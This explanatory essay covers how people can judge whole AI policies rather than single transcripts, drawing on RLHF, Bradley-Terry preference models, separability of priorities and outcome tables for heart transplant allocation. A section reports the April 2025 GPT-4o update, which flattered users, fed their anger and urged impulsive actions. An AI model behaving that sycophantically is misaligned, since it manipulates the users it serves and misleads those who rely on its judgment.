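# Eliciting human judgments of whole AI policies instead of single transcripts

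## What it means to judge a policy instead of a transcript

Policy-level elicitation means asking people to judge how an AI system behaves across all the cases it may meet. Developers usually show people single responses, ask which they prefer, and train the system on the answers. But a released chatbot has to answer any request a user might type, and each person whose judgments shaped it saw only a handful of responses. Some researchers now ask people to judge the whole policy by showing them rules, outcome figures, summaries or batches of responses. It is an open question whether people can meaningfully make such a judgment.

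In reinforcement learning, the branch of machine learning in which a system learns from rewards, a *policy* is a complete way of behaving. Lambert (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, gives the example of a thermostat that turns the heater on below 70°F and off otherwise. This rule is a complete policy because it sets the action at every temperature. A language model has vastly more possible inputs, and its outputs are partly random, so *Can You Trust Your Preference Models?* (Formenti, Agrawal and Garg, 2026) defines a policy as a function from each context to a probability distribution over responses. The standard notation is π(y | x), the probability that policy π produces response y to prompt x.

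Suppose a chatbot gets only three kinds of request: questions about medicine doses, requests for its opinion on an election, and requests for a cruel joke about a named colleague. If it can either answer or decline each kind, it has 2 × 2 × 2 = 8 possible policies. With ten kinds of request there are 1,024, and with thirty there are more than a billion. These counts include only deterministic policies, under which the chatbot always treats the same kind of request the same way. If it can instead answer any percentage of election questions, such as 80 or 81 percent, the number of possible policies is infinite.

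A *transcript* is the record of one conversation or one response, a single draw from the policy. A reader who sees this chatbot decline the joke in a transcript can rule out four of the eight deterministic policies, but learns nothing about its responses on doses or elections. If the chatbot's responses vary by chance, the reader learns only that it sometimes declines such jokes. A case-level judgment is a verdict on responses to one input, and a policy-level judgment is a verdict on how the system behaves across many inputs. Flanigan and Si (2026), in *Internal Pluralism and the Limits of Pairwise Comparisons*, make the same distinction for all kinds of automated decision rules, including language models. They point out that the designer wants to know which whole rule a person favors, while the usual question is about the output for one input.

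### How single judgments train a model

The usual method is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). In the basic form Lambert describes, developers first train a language model to follow instructions. Then they collect people's choices between responses and train a second model, the reward model, to predict those choices. Finally, they adjust the language model to produce responses that the reward model scores highly.

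Liu, Shi and Sun (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, give an example of such a choice from PRISM, a dataset of people's feedback on many language models. A person asked who the South African president is. One model replied "Jacob Zuma". Another named Cyril Ramaphosa, added that political positions change, and suggested checking recent sources. The second answer won. The prompt, the winning answer and the losing answer together make one row of training data. InstructGPT, OpenAI's 2022 model that set the pattern for later work, used about 33,000 prompts for its reward model and 31,000 for the final stage, by Lambert's account.

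The reward model gives each response a single number, r(x, y), for the quality of response y to prompt x. A formula from the statistics of paired comparisons, the Bradley-Terry model of 1952, links these numbers to people's choices:

P(y preferred to y′ at x) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(r(x, y) − r(x, y′))))

Two responses with equal scores each win half the time. A one-point lead gives the higher-scoring response a 73 percent chance of winning, and a 2.2-point lead gives it about a 90 percent chance. The model assumes that every response has a hidden strength at its prompt and that people's choices reflect these strengths with some noise. It also assumes that only the gap between two strengths matters, so adding ten points to every score doesn't change the probabilities.

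The Bradley-Terry model makes a stronger assumption than it seems to. *Preference learning made easy* (Zhang and Ranganath, 2025) gives an example: if people prefer A to B with probability 0.6 and B to C with probability 0.7, the model requires that they prefer A to C with probability of about 0.778. Real choices may not fit this pattern. *What Does Preference Learning Recover from Pairwise Comparison Data?* (Pukdee, Balcan and Ravikumar, 2026) proves that when they don't, fitting the formula finds the Bradley-Terry model closest to the true choice probabilities, where closeness gives more weight to pairs that are compared more often in the data. A developer therefore gets a set of scores whether or not the assumption holds.

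The formula also does not account for what the model does on other prompts. Flanigan and Si prove that Bradley-Terry and related models correspond to the special case in which a person's priorities are separable, meaning that their verdict on one input does not depend on the model's behavior on other inputs. RLHF also treats each response separately. As Lambert explains, one prompt and one response make up a complete episode, and the reward is assigned to that response alone. RLHF is now one part of a longer training process that also includes reinforcement learning on problems with checkable answers, but it is still the main method in the part that deals with preferences.

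### The preference between policies that the pipeline implies

Nobody in this process compares two policies, but the data imply a comparison. *Nash Learning from Human Feedback* (Munos, Valko and colleagues, 2023) defines it as the probability that people prefer a response drawn from the first policy to one drawn from the second for the same prompt, averaged over random draws of prompts and responses.

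P(π preferred to π′) = average over x, y and y′ of P(y preferred to y′ at x)

The first policy wins if the result is above one half. Researchers commonly call this number the win rate. *Efficient Best-of-N policy evaluation for inference-time alignment* (2026) notes that it does not depend on the Bradley-Terry model. Calculating it requires only the choice probabilities.

Some invented figures for the three-request chatbot illustrate the averaging. An open policy answers everything, while a careful one gives the same answers about doses but declines the election and joke requests. Suppose 60 percent of people prefer an answer to a refusal on the election question, and 30 percent do on the joke. Doses make up 60 percent of the traffic, elections 30 percent and jokes 10 percent. The policies tie on doses, which counts as 0.5, so the open policy wins narrowly with a win rate of 0.6 × 0.5 + 0.3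 × 0.6 + 0.1 × 0.3 = 0.51. If elections were instead 10 percent of the traffic and jokes 30 percent, its win rate would drop to 0.45 and the careful policy would win, even though nobody's preferences about any response had changed.

Zhang and Ranganath prove that, under two conditions, a win rate is essentially the only way to get from the same data to a ranking of policies. The first condition is that, when there is a single prompt and each side has a single response, the evaluation must go up when people's preference for the response goes up. The second is that every comparison must count in proportion to how often its prompt and responses occur. The result still allows a function that stretches the probabilities without changing their order. The proof is sound, but a critic of averaging would reject the second condition. Someone who thinks that one vicious joke outweighs a thousand slightly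 better dose answers does not want to count cases by their frequency.

Average reward and win rate can favor different policies. Standard training maximizes average reward, with a penalty for moving too far from the starting model. Munos and colleagues construct an example with three responses whose scores are 0, 2.20 and 0.69, and with human choices that fit the Bradley-Terry model perfectly. They allow only policies that produce the first response exactly twice as often as the second. A policy that mixes only those two has an average reward of 0.73. A policy that always gives the third response has an average reward of 0.69, but people prefer its output to the mixture's in 50 of 99 comparisons. The gap is tiny and the constraint looks artificial, but Munos and colleagues show that the usual penalty can impose a soft version of the constraint. When developers can pick any policy and Bradley-Terry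 holds, average reward and win rate agree on the best one.

Their other example is harder to dismiss. Suppose each response has a quality from 1 to 9, and a person always prefers the higher number. One policy produces responses of quality 2, 4 and 9 equally often, another 1, 6 and 8, and a third 3, 5 and 7. The first policy beats the second in five of nine comparisons, and by the same margin the second beats the third and the third beats the first. All three have an average quality of 5. So a person who ranks responses consistently has circular preferences between policies if policies are compared by how often their responses win.

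Policy-level elicitation asks people whether they agree with the average of transcript judgments that is meant to represent their views. They might disagree because they weight cases by what is at stake, look at the worst response instead of the typical one, or care how the treatment of one user compares with that of another. The average does have the advantage that every judgment in it concerns a text somebody read, whereas a verdict on a whole policy may be a reaction to how the policy was described. A disagreement between the two does not by itself show which is wrong.

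Formenti and colleagues distinguish two meanings of a preference probability. It can be the chance that a randomly chosen annotator prefers a response, or the degree to which a single decision maker leans toward it. They argue that the second reading is right for deciding what a model should do. A win rate of 0.6 could mean that four in ten people prefer the other policy's responses, or that one person mildly prefers this policy. Asking people directly about the policy could distinguish these cases, provided they have something sensible to look at.

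### What people see in place of the policy

Robotics researchers faced this problem before anyone trained language models on human feedback. In *Preference-Based Policy Learning* (2011), Akrour, Schoenauer and Sebag had a robot demonstrate a candidate policy and an expert rank it against earlier ones. The robot used the rankings to estimate how good any policy was, built a new candidate, and repeated the process. The researchers tested this with one robot in a maze and with two robots interacting. Their follow-up, *APRIL* (2012), used a better method for choosing candidates and reached a competent policy after a couple of dozen rankings on two simulated test problems, one of them a model of cancer treatment.

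The method ranks policies, and in that sense the expert was judging policies, but the expert saw only one trajectory, a single run of the robot. *Advances in Preference-based Reinforcement Learning* (2024) describes a related method that samples two policies, runs each from the same starting state, and treats the expert's choice between the two runs as a choice between the policies. This may be enough for a robot in a maze, since one run takes it through many situations, but one chatbot transcript covers only one request.

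Akrour and colleagues also explain why people can't judge a policy by inspecting it. The expert's preferences concern the robot's behavior, and a small change in a neural network's weights can change that behavior disproportionately. The same is true of a language model, and a member of the public can't learn anything from its weights. People therefore have to judge a *policy representation*, something shown in place of the policy. Policy representations take four main forms.

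| Representation | What a person might see for the three-request chatbot | What it leaves out |
|---|---|---|
| Rules | "Answer dose questions; give no opinion on elections; write no cruel jokes about real people" | The wording does not settle every case, and the model may not follow it. |
| Outcome table | The share of each kind of request that the chatbot answers, with error rates | The reader learns nothing about how the responses read, or about anything that nobody measured. |
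| Summary | A paragraph on how the chatbot typically behaves | Rare behavior drops out, along with whatever the writer took to be unimportant. |
| Sample set | Twenty transcripts from the chatbot's ordinary use | The pattern behind the samples is left to the reader, and so is anything too rare to turn up. |

The last omission is easy to underestimate. If the chatbot does something alarming once in a thousand conversations, a random set of twenty transcripts will miss it about 98% of the time.

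In practice the forms mix. OpenAI's Model Spec, its public document on how its models should behave, combines rules with short examples of compliant and non-compliant replies. In one example, a user wants a business plan for a tobacco company. The compliant reply starts on the plan, while the non-compliant reply first asks for an ethical justification. According to OpenAI's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026), the document aims to make the most important decisions understandable without capturing every detail. It covers the model but not other parts of the product, such as memory and monitoring, which also affect what a user gets.

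### Three tests of a meaningful judgment

A person's verdict on a policy should count as a judgment of that policy only if they understand what the policy does, they stand by the verdict after considering concrete cases, and the description they were given accurately represents the system.

OpenAI concedes that nobody, including its own staff, can hold all of a model's behaviors in their head, so understanding a policy can't require knowing everything the model will do. A more reasonable standard is that someone who has read the rules or the summary can predict how the chatbot will respond to a new request better than someone who hasn't, when neither has seen the request before. If they can't, they are approving the text rather than the chatbot's behavior.

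A person might approve the rule against opinions on elections, then watch the chatbot refuse to explain how two candidates' tax plans differ. They may withdraw their approval, which means they had never approved of this policy. They may also decide that some refusals of this kind are acceptable, in which case their approval stands. It would be a mistake to assume that the reaction to the case is always the better judgment, because then asking about the policy would be pointless. OpenAI reports that its staff can often reach real consensus once they write down the tradeoffs precisely enough to make disagreements concrete. That is encouraging, but it is one company's account of its own drafting, and its employees have far more time and background than a member of the public answering a survey.

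The last requirement is that the policy people judge is the one the model follows. Somebody can understand a set of rules perfectly and stand by it through every hard case, even though the model behaves differently. OpenAI acknowledges that its production models do not yet fully reflect the Model Spec. Training can lag behind revisions to the text or accidentally teach conflicting behavior. It also cannot cover every situation, and a model may generalize from it in unintended ways. Rules are therefore the representation most likely to be wrong about the system, though they are the easiest to understand. Transcripts drawn from the model accurately show how it behaved in those conversations, but the reader has to infer the policy from them.

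## Deciding when single comparisons are not enough

Judging a whole policy takes more work than choosing between two answers, and the description people judge may not match the model. Developers should therefore use single comparisons when they can learn the same thing from them. Single comparisons fall short when a person's view of an answer depends on how the system responds to other prompts, or on who else sends the same prompt. Only the first case requires asking about the policy as a whole.

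### Preferences over whole rules

Flanigan and Si formalize how a verdict on one answer can depend on other prompts. They start with a *decision rule*, a function F that picks one output for every input (in other words, a deterministic policy). A person evaluates rules by several *priorities*. Each priority has a utility function u(F), which gives a single number to the whole rule, and a weight for its importance to the person. In their running example, the rule decides which of two groups to spare from a runaway trolley. Somebody might want the rule to save as many people as possible, protect their own family, and avoid putting most of the harm on one protected group.

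A comparison asks about a single input x and two possible outputs, y and y′. To work out what a priority implies for it, Flanigan and Si take a *background rule* F and change only its output at x, once to y and once to y′. They call this operation *local projection*. The two resulting rules differ in utility by

Δ = u(F with y at x) − u(F with y′ at x)

A positive Δ is a reason to choose y, provided that the system follows F everywhere else.

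For somebody who wants to save as many people as possible, sparing the larger group improves the rule by the same amount whatever happens at other junctions. A priority is *perfectly separable* if Δ is the same for every background rule. But somebody concerned about protected groups has a reason to spare whichever group the rule mostly harms at other junctions. A priority is *inseparable* at a comparison if Δ is positive for some background rules and negative for others.

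The Bradley-Terry model is the separable special case. If every output has a score r(x, y), we can define a rule's utility as the sum of its outputs' scores over all inputs. Changing one output then changes the utility by the difference between the new and old outputs' scores, whatever the rule outputs elsewhere. Conversely, if all of a person's priorities are perfectly separable, the weighted gains at each input add up to one score per output. The equivalence also assumes that the person can always choose one of the two outputs.

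### An example with two goods

The smallest example in Flanigan and Si has two people, a and b, and two equally valuable goods. A rule decides who gets each good, so there are four possible rules. An egalitarian scores a rule by the average benefit of whoever gets less, doubled for convenience.

| Rule | First good goes to | Second good goes to | Egalitarian score |
|---|---|---|---|
| aa | a | a | 0 |
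| ab | a | b | 1 |
| ba | b | a | 1 |
| bb | b | b | 0 |

The egalitarian is now asked who should get the first good. If the second good goes to b, choosing a produces ab instead of bb, a gain of 1. If the second good goes to a, choosing a produces aa instead of ba, a loss of 1. Two of the four background rules give the second good to b and two give it to a, so the evidence for choosing a is +1, +1, −1 and −1, which sums to zero. The same happens with the question about the second good. A person who cares only about equality therefore has no reason to prefer either answer to either question, although they would immediately choose ab over aa if asked to compare the rules themselves.

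Flanigan and Si call a priority *perfectly inseparable* if the evidence splits this way at every comparison, with half of the background rules favoring each output by the same amount. They prove that adding or removing such a priority doesn't change a person's choice probabilities, apart from the overall level of noise. Local comparisons therefore can't reveal the priority, even if the learner has unlimited answers to every possible question. Knowing in advance that the person might hold it doesn't help, because the data would look the same for any weight from zero up to, but not including, one.

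The learned rule can be very bad as a result. Suppose somebody puts 90 percent of the weight on equality and 10 percent on helping a, who is a relative. In the comparisons, the concern for equality cancels out and the family preference remains, so they lean toward a both times and the learner ranks aa highest. By the person's own weights, aa scores 0.10, ab scores 0.95, and the worst rule, bb, scores 0. The more weight the person puts on equality, the closer the learned rule's score gets to the worst rule's score.

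Priorities that don't cancel exactly can mislead the learner. Suppose a person wants a to receive 55 percent of the goods and b 45 percent, and penalizes squared deviations from those shares. The balanced rules ab and ba score −0.005, aa scores −0.405 and bb scores −0.605. On the first good, choosing a gains 0.6 if the second good goes to b and loses 0.4 if it goes to a. Averaged over the background rules, the person leans slightly toward a. The same is true for the second good, so the learner again settles on aa, even though the person wanted a nearly equal split. The separable model fits the answers perfectly, so the developer gets no warning that it is wrong.

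In other cases no separable model fits. Flanigan and Si note that inseparable priorities can even produce circular choices between outputs. A developer may blame careless annotators for this, when the annotators have consistent views about rules but can't express them by answering the question they were asked.

### Do real judges behave this way?

The cancellation assumes symmetry. In the model, a person combines the evidence from all background rules and gives a background that no developer would ever release as much weight as a likely one. A real judge may well assume a single background.

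This changes the result, though not always for the better. If the egalitarian has the rule ab in mind, they give the first good to a because the second goes to b, and the second to b because the first goes to a. The learner then recovers ab, which is a best rule. But if the egalitarian assumes at each question that b gets the other good, they choose a both times and the learner ends up with aa. Single comparisons can therefore convey an inseparable priority, but the result depends on what the person assumes about the other good, which the learner doesn't observe.

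A developer could state the background in the question, for example by adding that the other good goes to b. This works for two goods, but for a chatbot the developer would have to describe how the system responds to related prompts, and the question would then be partly about the policy.

The result can also hold with more than two goods. With four equal goods, for example, the other three can be distributed in eight ways, which still split four against four. For three or more recipients, Flanigan and Si prove that egalitarianism is inseparable at every comparison as long as every possible choice between recipients sometimes comes up, though the evidence need not cancel exactly.

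A more serious limitation is that all their examples are about allocating benefits or harms. Flanigan and Si chose such tasks because it is easy to describe everything the rule might do. They argue that their results also apply to language models because the results concern the information in a comparison. The mathematics does carry over, but they don't test how much of what people want from a chatbot is inseparable.

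Equal treatment is the most obvious candidate for a value that single comparisons can't capture. In Flanigan and Si's version, two recipients differ only in a protected characteristic, and each competes with the same third person for a good. An allocation rule treats the two equally if both win or both lose. A chatbot faces the same problem when one user asks for a joke about the leader of one party and another user asks for one about the leader of the rival party. It treats the parties equally if it writes both jokes or declines both. An annotator who sees only one of the requests, and must choose between a harmless joke and a polite refusal, can't tell which response would be even-handed. However, annotators can probably judge much else one response at a time, because working code and accurate facts are good whatever the model does elsewhere.

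Some problems with single comparisons can be addressed without asking people to judge the whole policy. For example, a person may be torn between two outputs because their priorities conflict in that case. Flanigan and Si examined 20 existing interviews about who should receive a kidney and found signs of indecision, such as hedging or going back and forth, in 18 of them. In their simulations, forcing undecided people to choose lost at most 2.6 percent of the utility at stake on average, but between 17 and 39 percent on the worst input. Adding "undecided" as a possible answer to each comparison usually allowed the learner to find the simulated people's priorities with fewer questions.

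It would help less with the two goods. The egalitarian could report being undecided, but so could someone who doesn't care who gets what. To tell them apart, Flanigan and Si suggest asking people to state their priorities in words, translating these into utility functions, and using comparisons to estimate the weights. They acknowledge that the translation may go wrong. Estimating the weight of a perfectly inseparable priority would still require a different kind of question, because comparisons carry no information about it.

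### When people prefer a mixture

The win rate described earlier scores a random mixture of two policies as the average of its parts. *Preference learning along multiple criteria* (Bhatia, Pananjady and colleagues, 2021) gives an example in which people don't judge mixtures this way. One self-driving policy aims for comfort and another for speed, and 60 percent of people prefer the comfortable one. A third policy picks one of the two at random with equal probability. Averaging predicts that it wins 45 percent of comparisons with the comfortable policy, because half the time it is the comfortable policy and wins 50 percent, and half the time it is the fast policy and wins 40 percent. Yet a majority in the example prefers the mixture to each of the other two, because the comfortable policy is too slow and the fast one too rough, while the mixture is acceptable in both speed and comfort.

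These figures are illustrative, but Bhatia and colleagues also ran a study. They built five driving policies, A to E, and had 50 people compare every pair. Policy C beat each of the others. Before collecting any data, they set minimum acceptable scores on five criteria, including predictability and collision risk. They used the 50 people's answers to calculate which mixture of policies came closest to meeting these minimums against any opponent. Two versions of the minimums gave two mixtures, which 41 people compared with the original policies. The table compares their choices with the result that averaging the first round would predict.

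| Comparison | Predicted by averaging | Observed |
|---|---|---|
| Mixture of 65% E, 31% C and 4% others, against C | 42% | 66% |
| The same mixture, against E | 53% | 51% |
| Mixture of 31% E, 30% C and 39% others, against C | 40% | 29% |
| The same mixture, against E | 52% | 39% |

The mixture that was mostly E beat C by 27 votes to 14, which is hard to reconcile with averaging. It nearly tied with E, 21 votes to 20, so the study gives only weak support for the idea that a majority prefers a mixture to each of its main parts. The other mixture did worse than averaging predicts, so people weren't simply drawn to variety. The samples were small, and Bhatia and colleagues could not ensure that the same people took part in both rounds.

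These cars also differ from a chatbot that picks one of two policies for each user. The car picked a policy again every 18 time steps, so on the longer routes viewers saw the mixture within a single run, whereas no single transcript from such a chatbot would show it. The study is decent evidence that people's judgments of the parts can fail to predict their judgment of the whole, but it doesn't establish that they care how different treatments are spread across users.

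### One prompt, many senders

A transcript shows one user, but many people may send the same words for different reasons. A reader who pictures a worried parent will judge the same answer differently from one who pictures a poisoner. In *Claude's Constitution*, from Anthropic, Askell, Carlsmith and colleagues (2026) ask Claude to imagine 1,000 different users asking which common household chemicals combine to make a dangerous gas. Most of these users are probably curious or want to stay safe, and the information is easy to find, so Askell and colleagues think Claude can probably explain which chemicals to keep apart. They want Claude to hesitate more over a request for detailed instructions for making such gases. They describe Claude's decisions about how to respond as "more like policies than individual choices" because so many people with different intentions write to it.

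Suppose that 990 of 1,000 senders each gain 1 unit from an answer, and that the other 10 each use it to cause h units of harm. Refusing everyone is worth 0 and answering everyone is worth 990 − 10h, so answering is better when h is below 99. If only one sender in 1,000 would cause harm, the limit rises to 999, and at one in a million it is 999,999. Askell and colleagues hold that some tasks are dangerous enough to refuse even at those rates. They also think that other requests are fine to answer even if most senders intend harm, because the possible harm is small or the benefit to everyone else is large. With 900 ill-intentioned senders out of 1,000, answering is still better if each causes less than about 0.11 units of harm.

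The gains and harms should include only the difference the answer makes. If every sender could find the same information with a quick search, both shrink. There may also be a better option than answering fully or refusing. Suppose a partial answer, which explains what not to mix and why, gives each of the 990 senders 0.8 units and lets the other 10 do only a tenth of the harm. The partial answer is then worth 792 − h, which is better than the full answer when h is above 22 and better than refusing when h is below 792.

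Ordinary comparisons can get this badly wrong. Suppose each annotator pictures one sender at random and chooses what is best for that person to receive, all things considered. About 99 percent will prefer the full answer to a refusal, whether h is 5 or 5 million. The vote reflects how common each kind of sender is, but not how much harm the rare ones do. Annotators who know about the other senders can take the stakes into account, but a standard comparison doesn't include information about them. OpenAI noted that participants in one of its studies judged prompts in isolation.

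The calculation doesn't depend on what the model does with other prompts, so the concern behind it is separable. Annotators can address it in a single comparison if the developer tells them roughly who sends the prompt and what could go wrong. Those estimates are hard to get because developers can't observe most users' intentions. Askell and colleagues mention one case that does involve several prompts, in which a user splits a harmful task into pieces that look harmless on their own. Whether the model should supply one piece then depends on whether it supplies the others.

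The exercise is guidance for a model, and we can't infer from it whether human judges can use it well. People often find it hard to weigh a very small chance of a very large harm, and imagining a thousand senders may help less when only one in a million is dangerous.

### The GPT-4o update

In April 2025 OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, one of the models behind ChatGPT, and withdrew it within days because it was sycophantic. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the updated model flattered users and also validated their doubts, fueled their anger and urged impulsive actions. The company finished the rollout on Friday, April 25. By Sunday it had decided the behavior was unacceptable, and that night it changed the model's standing instructions. It began restoring the previous version on Monday.

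Approval of single responses had helped produce this behavior. The update added a reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings of ChatGPT's responses. OpenAI believes this and several other changes together weakened its main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. Each change had looked beneficial when the company tested it separately.

Pre-release checks gave conflicting results. Automated evaluations generally looked good, and the small group of users who tried the new version seemed to like it. Some of the company's expert testers, who spend a long time interacting with each new model, said its behavior felt slightly off. None of the evaluations required for release measured sycophancy. OpenAI sided with the users and released the update, which it later called the wrong decision. The testers came closer to judging the policy because they based their impressions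 on many interactions.

In *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, its first statement on the episode, OpenAI wrote that it had relied too much on short-term feedback and had not fully accounted for how people's interactions with ChatGPT change over time. Ratings of single responses would miss this. Praise for a business plan is useful only if the model would have criticized a bad plan. Someone who receives one warm response to a decent plan can't tell whether the model would have been as warm about any plan, and may reasonably give it a thumbs-up. Sycophancy is an inseparable concern because the value of that response depends on what the model does elsewhere.

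The episode is an imperfect test of this explanation. OpenAI described its analysis of the causes as an early assessment, and the ratings were one of several changes. The people who liked the responses may not have been those who later objected. The ratings also came from the users the model was flattering, and an independent annotator might have spotted the problem in a single transcript, especially one in which the model encouraged a rash decision. The episode is good evidence that users can approve of individual responses when the developer would reject the disposition that produces them, but weaker evidence that better case-level judgments would have failed.

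OpenAI responded by moving toward judging the whole policy. It committed to explicitly approving a model's behavior before each launch and to blocking a launch over qualitative concerns even when user tests look good. It also said it was exploring ways to collect broader public feedback on ChatGPT's default behavior, "not just interaction by interaction, but over time".

### A test for when single comparisons suffice

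The definition of separability suggests a test that a developer could run on a sample of prompts. The developer would ask people to choose between two answers, then describe two opposite ways the system might behave on related prompts and ask them to choose again under each. For the joke about one party's leader, the developer would tell them in one version that the chatbot writes similar jokes about the rival leader, and in the other that it refuses. If many people change their choice, single comparisons will lose or distort what they care about, and they need to judge the answers to related prompts together or the policy as a whole.

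If the annotators' choices stay the same, researchers can describe the people who send the prompt and the harm that some of them could do, and ask again. If the choices change at this point, annotators need this information in the comparison, but they don't necessarily need to judge the policy. If the choices stay the same both times, case-level comparisons are probably enough to decide which answer is better for that prompt.

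The test can show that a concern is inseparable but can't prove that it is separable, because there are too many possible backgrounds to try. The developer should therefore choose the two backgrounds that seem most likely to change people's minds. People may also react differently to a described background than to the real behavior. Knowing which answer is better for a prompt also doesn't tell the developer how often the model will fail to give it, and measuring rare failures requires a large enough sample.

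Passing the test also doesn't settle how to choose between two finished models when each is better on different prompts. The win rate weights prompts by how often they occur. If people reject that weighting, the developer has to ask them about the tradeoff directly, even if all their preferences are separable.

For the chatbot that answers questions about doses, elections and jokes, developers applying the test would probably use single comparisons for some topics and ask about the whole policy for others. The correct dose of a medicine does not depend on what the chatbot does elsewhere, so single comparisons can teach accuracy. Judging an answer about the lethal dose requires a description of who is asking. A cruel joke hurts the colleague it names whether or not the chatbot would mock somebody else, so single comparisons can work there too. But a person may accept the chatbot's frank opinion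 of one candidate only if it would be equally frank about the other, so developers most need to ask about the whole policy when the topic is elections.

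## Comparing policies by their measured outcomes

One way to ask people about a whole policy is to show them tables of results for two policies and ask which they prefer. A transplant system might save more years of life under one policy but treat fewer poor patients than under another, and a person can weigh these results without reading thousands of individual decisions. Some officials already choose policies this way. *Robust Optimization with Decision-Dependent Information Discovery* (Vayanos, Georghiou and Yu, 2025) reports that the committee that revises the American rules for allocating kidneys examines the simulated results of many candidate policies, such as the number of recipients in each age group, before choosing one.

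In *Preference Elicitation for Policy Optimization and Application to Aligning Heart Transplantation*, Zilberstein, Anagnostides and colleagues (2026) asked people to compare tables of results and used the answers to estimate how much each person cared about each result. They then computed a new policy for allocating hearts and tested it in simulation.

### Why ask about results

The usual method is to ask people about the decisions themselves. To set the weights in a new scoring system for allocating organs, the American transplant authorities showed people pairs of patient attributes, such as blood type and distance from the donor, and asked which should count for more. Other researchers have asked which of two patients should get a kidney.

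Zilberstein and colleagues argue that such questions confuse means with ends. Ranking patients is a means, so a person who ranks them has to guess what results the ranking will produce. Someone who wants to save as many years of life as possible might put the sickest patient first, not knowing that very sick patients may not live long after the operation. Zilberstein and colleagues would rather have people say what the system should achieve and let an optimization program work out which patients to choose. They add that weights on patient attributes don't give the program a goal to optimize.

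The argument assumes that people care about the choice between two patients only because of its results. Someone who believes that the patient who has waited longest has a right to the next heart cares about the decision itself, and would reasonably object to being told that the decision is only a means to an outcome. People's answers about pairs of patients can also be unstable, which is a separate reason to avoid such questions.

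### The comparison screen

Clinical experts helped to choose six results for the study. This is one of the comparisons a participant might see:

| Result | Option A | Option B |
|---|---|---|
| Average life years gained per donor heart | 9.7 | 10.4 |
| Patients without a transplant who survive a year on the waitlist | 53.5% | 67.4% |
| Waitlisted patients who get a transplant within a year | 77.1% | 75.2% |
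| Patients from economically distressed areas who get a transplant | 62.6% | 57.2% |
| Patients who are biologically hard to match who get a transplant | 26.0% | 26.8% |
| Average distance a heart travels | 854 miles | 805 miles |

The life years gained are the extra years a recipient can expect to live compared with staying on the waitlist. Patients are hard to match if they have blood type O or antibodies that rule out many donors. The screen also converts the percentages into yearly totals. Under option B, there are 692 fewer deaths on the waitlist, but 95 fewer transplants within a year of listing and 55 fewer transplants for people from distressed areas. The participant chooses A, B or "too close to call", and can write a reason.

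### From answers to weights

The method assumes that each person has a *linear utility*. It rescales every result to run from 0 to 1, with 1 the best (for distance, the shortest), and scores a policy as a weighted sum:

u(x) = w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + … + w₆x₆

The weights are never negative and add up to 1. A person prefers A to B if A has the higher score, so every answer rules out some weights. Suppose there were only two results, and A was better by 0.2 on the first and worse by 0.1 on the second. Choosing A would mean that 0.2w₁ > 0.1w₂, so w₁ is more than one third.

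With six results, each answer rules out the possible weights on one side of a flat surface, called a *cutting plane*. The program finds a point near the center of the remaining weights and constructs two tables that would tie for a person with exactly those weights. It makes the tables differ in the direction where the remaining weights vary most, so that either answer rules out many of them. If the person says the tables are too close to call, the program keeps only the weights that make them nearly equal.

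This is quick at first but can stall before it has determined the weights, so the program switches to *sieving* after 30 questions. It starts from a grid of millions of possible tables, scaled so that the six values in a person's favorite table are in the same proportions as their weights. Finding the favorite therefore reveals the weights. The program removes the tables that earlier answers ruled out and draws a small random sample from the rest. The person sorts the sample through pairwise comparisons, and the program uses that order to discard every table that cannot beat the current favorite. It repeats these steps until few tables are left. Zilberstein and colleagues prove an upper limit on the expected number of questions, and this limit grows a little faster than the square of the number of results.

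### Why the utility is linear

Without some such assumption, the amount of information needed to find the best table for two people can grow exponentially with the number of results. Zilberstein and colleagues prove this for the case where we know only that improving a result never makes a policy worse for anybody. In that case, among the tables that score well on exactly half of the results and zero on the others, a person could accept any selection and reject the rest, because none of these tables is at least as good as another on every result.

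There are only 20 of these tables with six results, but 705,432 with the 22 results that Vayanos and colleagues recorded for each kidney policy. The theorem is therefore a good reason to assume some structure when there are many results, but a weaker one when there are six, because asking each person twenty yes-or-no questions would solve the proof's example.

Linearity also limits which preferences a score can represent. It requires a fixed exchange rate between results, so it can't represent a person who refuses any policy under which waitlist survival drops below 80 percent, or who cares less about each further gain. It also can't represent a concern for equality unless the table has a row for it. Suppose the table gives separate treatment rates for two groups. A policy that treats 50 percent of each group is halfway between one that treats 90 percent of the first group and 10 percent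 of the second, and one that does the reverse. Its linear score is the average of theirs, so it can't be higher than both, even for a person who prefers equal treatment.

Adding a row for the gap between the groups solves this problem, so outcome tables can capture inseparable priorities such as equal treatment. The heart study's table has no such row. It gives the transplant rate for patients from distressed areas, and the method assumes that a higher rate is always better, even if the rate is already above everyone else's.

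### What the participants wanted

Twenty-six people completed the study, answering 39.8 questions on average (range 17 to 74). Another 22 gave up after an average of 8.3 questions, and Zilberstein and colleagues excluded them. Those who finished came from academic communities, and 14 had doctorates. The results therefore show what some patient, highly educated people can do, and the dropout rate suggests that many others would find the task tedious or too hard.

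Each participant then compared ten more pairs of tables, chosen at random. The weights learned for each person predicted 75.8 percent of these answers exactly, or 80.0 percent after excluding answers of "too close to call". Guessing would get about half right, so the participants were clearly not answering at random. Accuracy rises to 91.2 percent when counting wrong predictions as correct if the two scores are within 0.1, but this standard accepts either answer for those pairs. Zilberstein and colleagues do not report how well the group's average weights would have predicted each person's answers, so it is hard to tell how much of the accuracy came from learning individual differences.

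They also checked whether a language model could predict people's answers better than the linear weights by reading their written reasons. For the thirteen participants who had given reasons, the linear weights predicted 82.3 percent of answers, and the best language model method predicted 79.2 percent. The difference was four answers out of 130, and two of the three models were small, so the result is only weak evidence that people's preferences are linear.

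On average, participants put the most weight on life years gained (0.37) and waitlist survival (0.28), but they disagreed a lot, with standard deviations of 0.17 and 0.20. The weights also depend on the range of each outcome. Life years run from 5 to 22 and waitlist survival from 50 to 100 percent, so one more life year per heart is worth about as much as 3.9 percentage points of waitlist survival.

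An invented example shows how much the disagreement matters. Policies P and Q have the rescaled results below, and a second person cares more than average about disadvantaged patients.

| Result | Mean weight | Second person's weight | P | Q |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Life years gained | 0.37 | 0.20 | 0.6 | 0.4 |
| Waitlist survival | 0.28 | 0.21 | 0.7 | 0.6 |
| Transplant within a year | 0.12 | 0.12 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
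| Transplant rate, distressed areas | 0.09 | 0.17 | 0.4 | 0.7 |
| Transplant rate, hard to match | 0.10 | 0.26 | 0.3 | 0.7 |
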